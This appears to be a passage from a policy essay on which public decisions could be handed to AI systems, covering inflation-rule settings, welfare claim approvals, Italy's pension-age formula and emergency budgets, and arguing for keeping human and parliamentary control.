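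But the same precision creates a temptation to change the settings later. In the earlier example, the government would gain 4.5 by changing the weight from four to one once workers had agreed wages in the expectation of low inflation. Dismissing a governor causes a public row, but a changed setting might go unnoticed, and workers who suspected such a change would expect high inflation from the start. The law would therefore have to protect the settings as firmly as it protects a governor. Caputo's rule that important updates need a public procedure would help.

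Testing is also difficult. A central bank that sets rates eight times a year makes 80 decisions in a decade, but it might face only one or two major shocks in that time. A sensible first step would be to have the system publish a recommendation before each meeting while the committee continues to decide, which would build a record without giving up control. The committee might come to follow the advice automatically, so its members should have to record their own views before they see it.

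Deciding benefit claims involves several kinds of decision. Approving a claim that clearly meets the rules gives a person money, and delaying it can harm them. Refusing a claim or demanding repayment uses the power of the state against someone who may have no savings. Engin and colleagues list a single welfare decision among the kinds that may belong to the non-delegable core, but their reasons apply much more to a refusal than to an approval. If 80,000 of 100,000 claims were clear approvals, software could pay those at once and officials would have more time for the other 20,000.

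This works only if approval is safe for the claimant. To avoid repeating the Dutch scandal, the state should bear the loss when its system approves a claim by mistake. Somebody also has to track how many claims from each group go to the slow queue, since sending too many from one group can do harm without refusing anybody. Officials who handle the harder claims would keep the skills needed to take over the rest.

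Raising the pension age involves both arithmetic and a conflict over who should pay. An AI system could estimate the savings, show how each version would affect workers born in different years, and search for people whom the reform would leave without an income. Monti's government badly needed that help. But calculation can't settle how much of the burden older workers should bear, and the decision fails Tucker's test that an agency should not make big choices about who gets what. Repealing the law later would not give back the extra years that people had already worked.

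Italy already uses a formula to help set its retirement age, which the law links to life expectancy. The formula is easy to defend because parliament voted for it, anybody can check the calculation, and a later parliament can suspend it. Replacing it with an AI system that weighed many factors might produce a better retirement age, but would remove the features that make the formula acceptable.

**An emergency budget** is the decision governments have most often wanted an outsider to make, and the one AI suits worst. Monti's government passed its emergency budget within weeks, so speed is not the main difficulty. Technocrats' contribution in a crisis was largely political. Papademos made it possible for rival parties to sit in one cabinet, and lenders learned something about the prime minister from his choice of Stournaras. An AI system could do neither job well if the parties distrusted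 whoever wrote its instructions and lenders knew that the government could change those instructions overnight.

Ministers could still use an AI system to estimate within hours what each tax or cut would raise and which households would lose most. Parliament would need the same access, because its members may have only days to decide and may be too afraid of default to reject the measures. If only the cabinet had the system, members would vote on figures they had no time to check.
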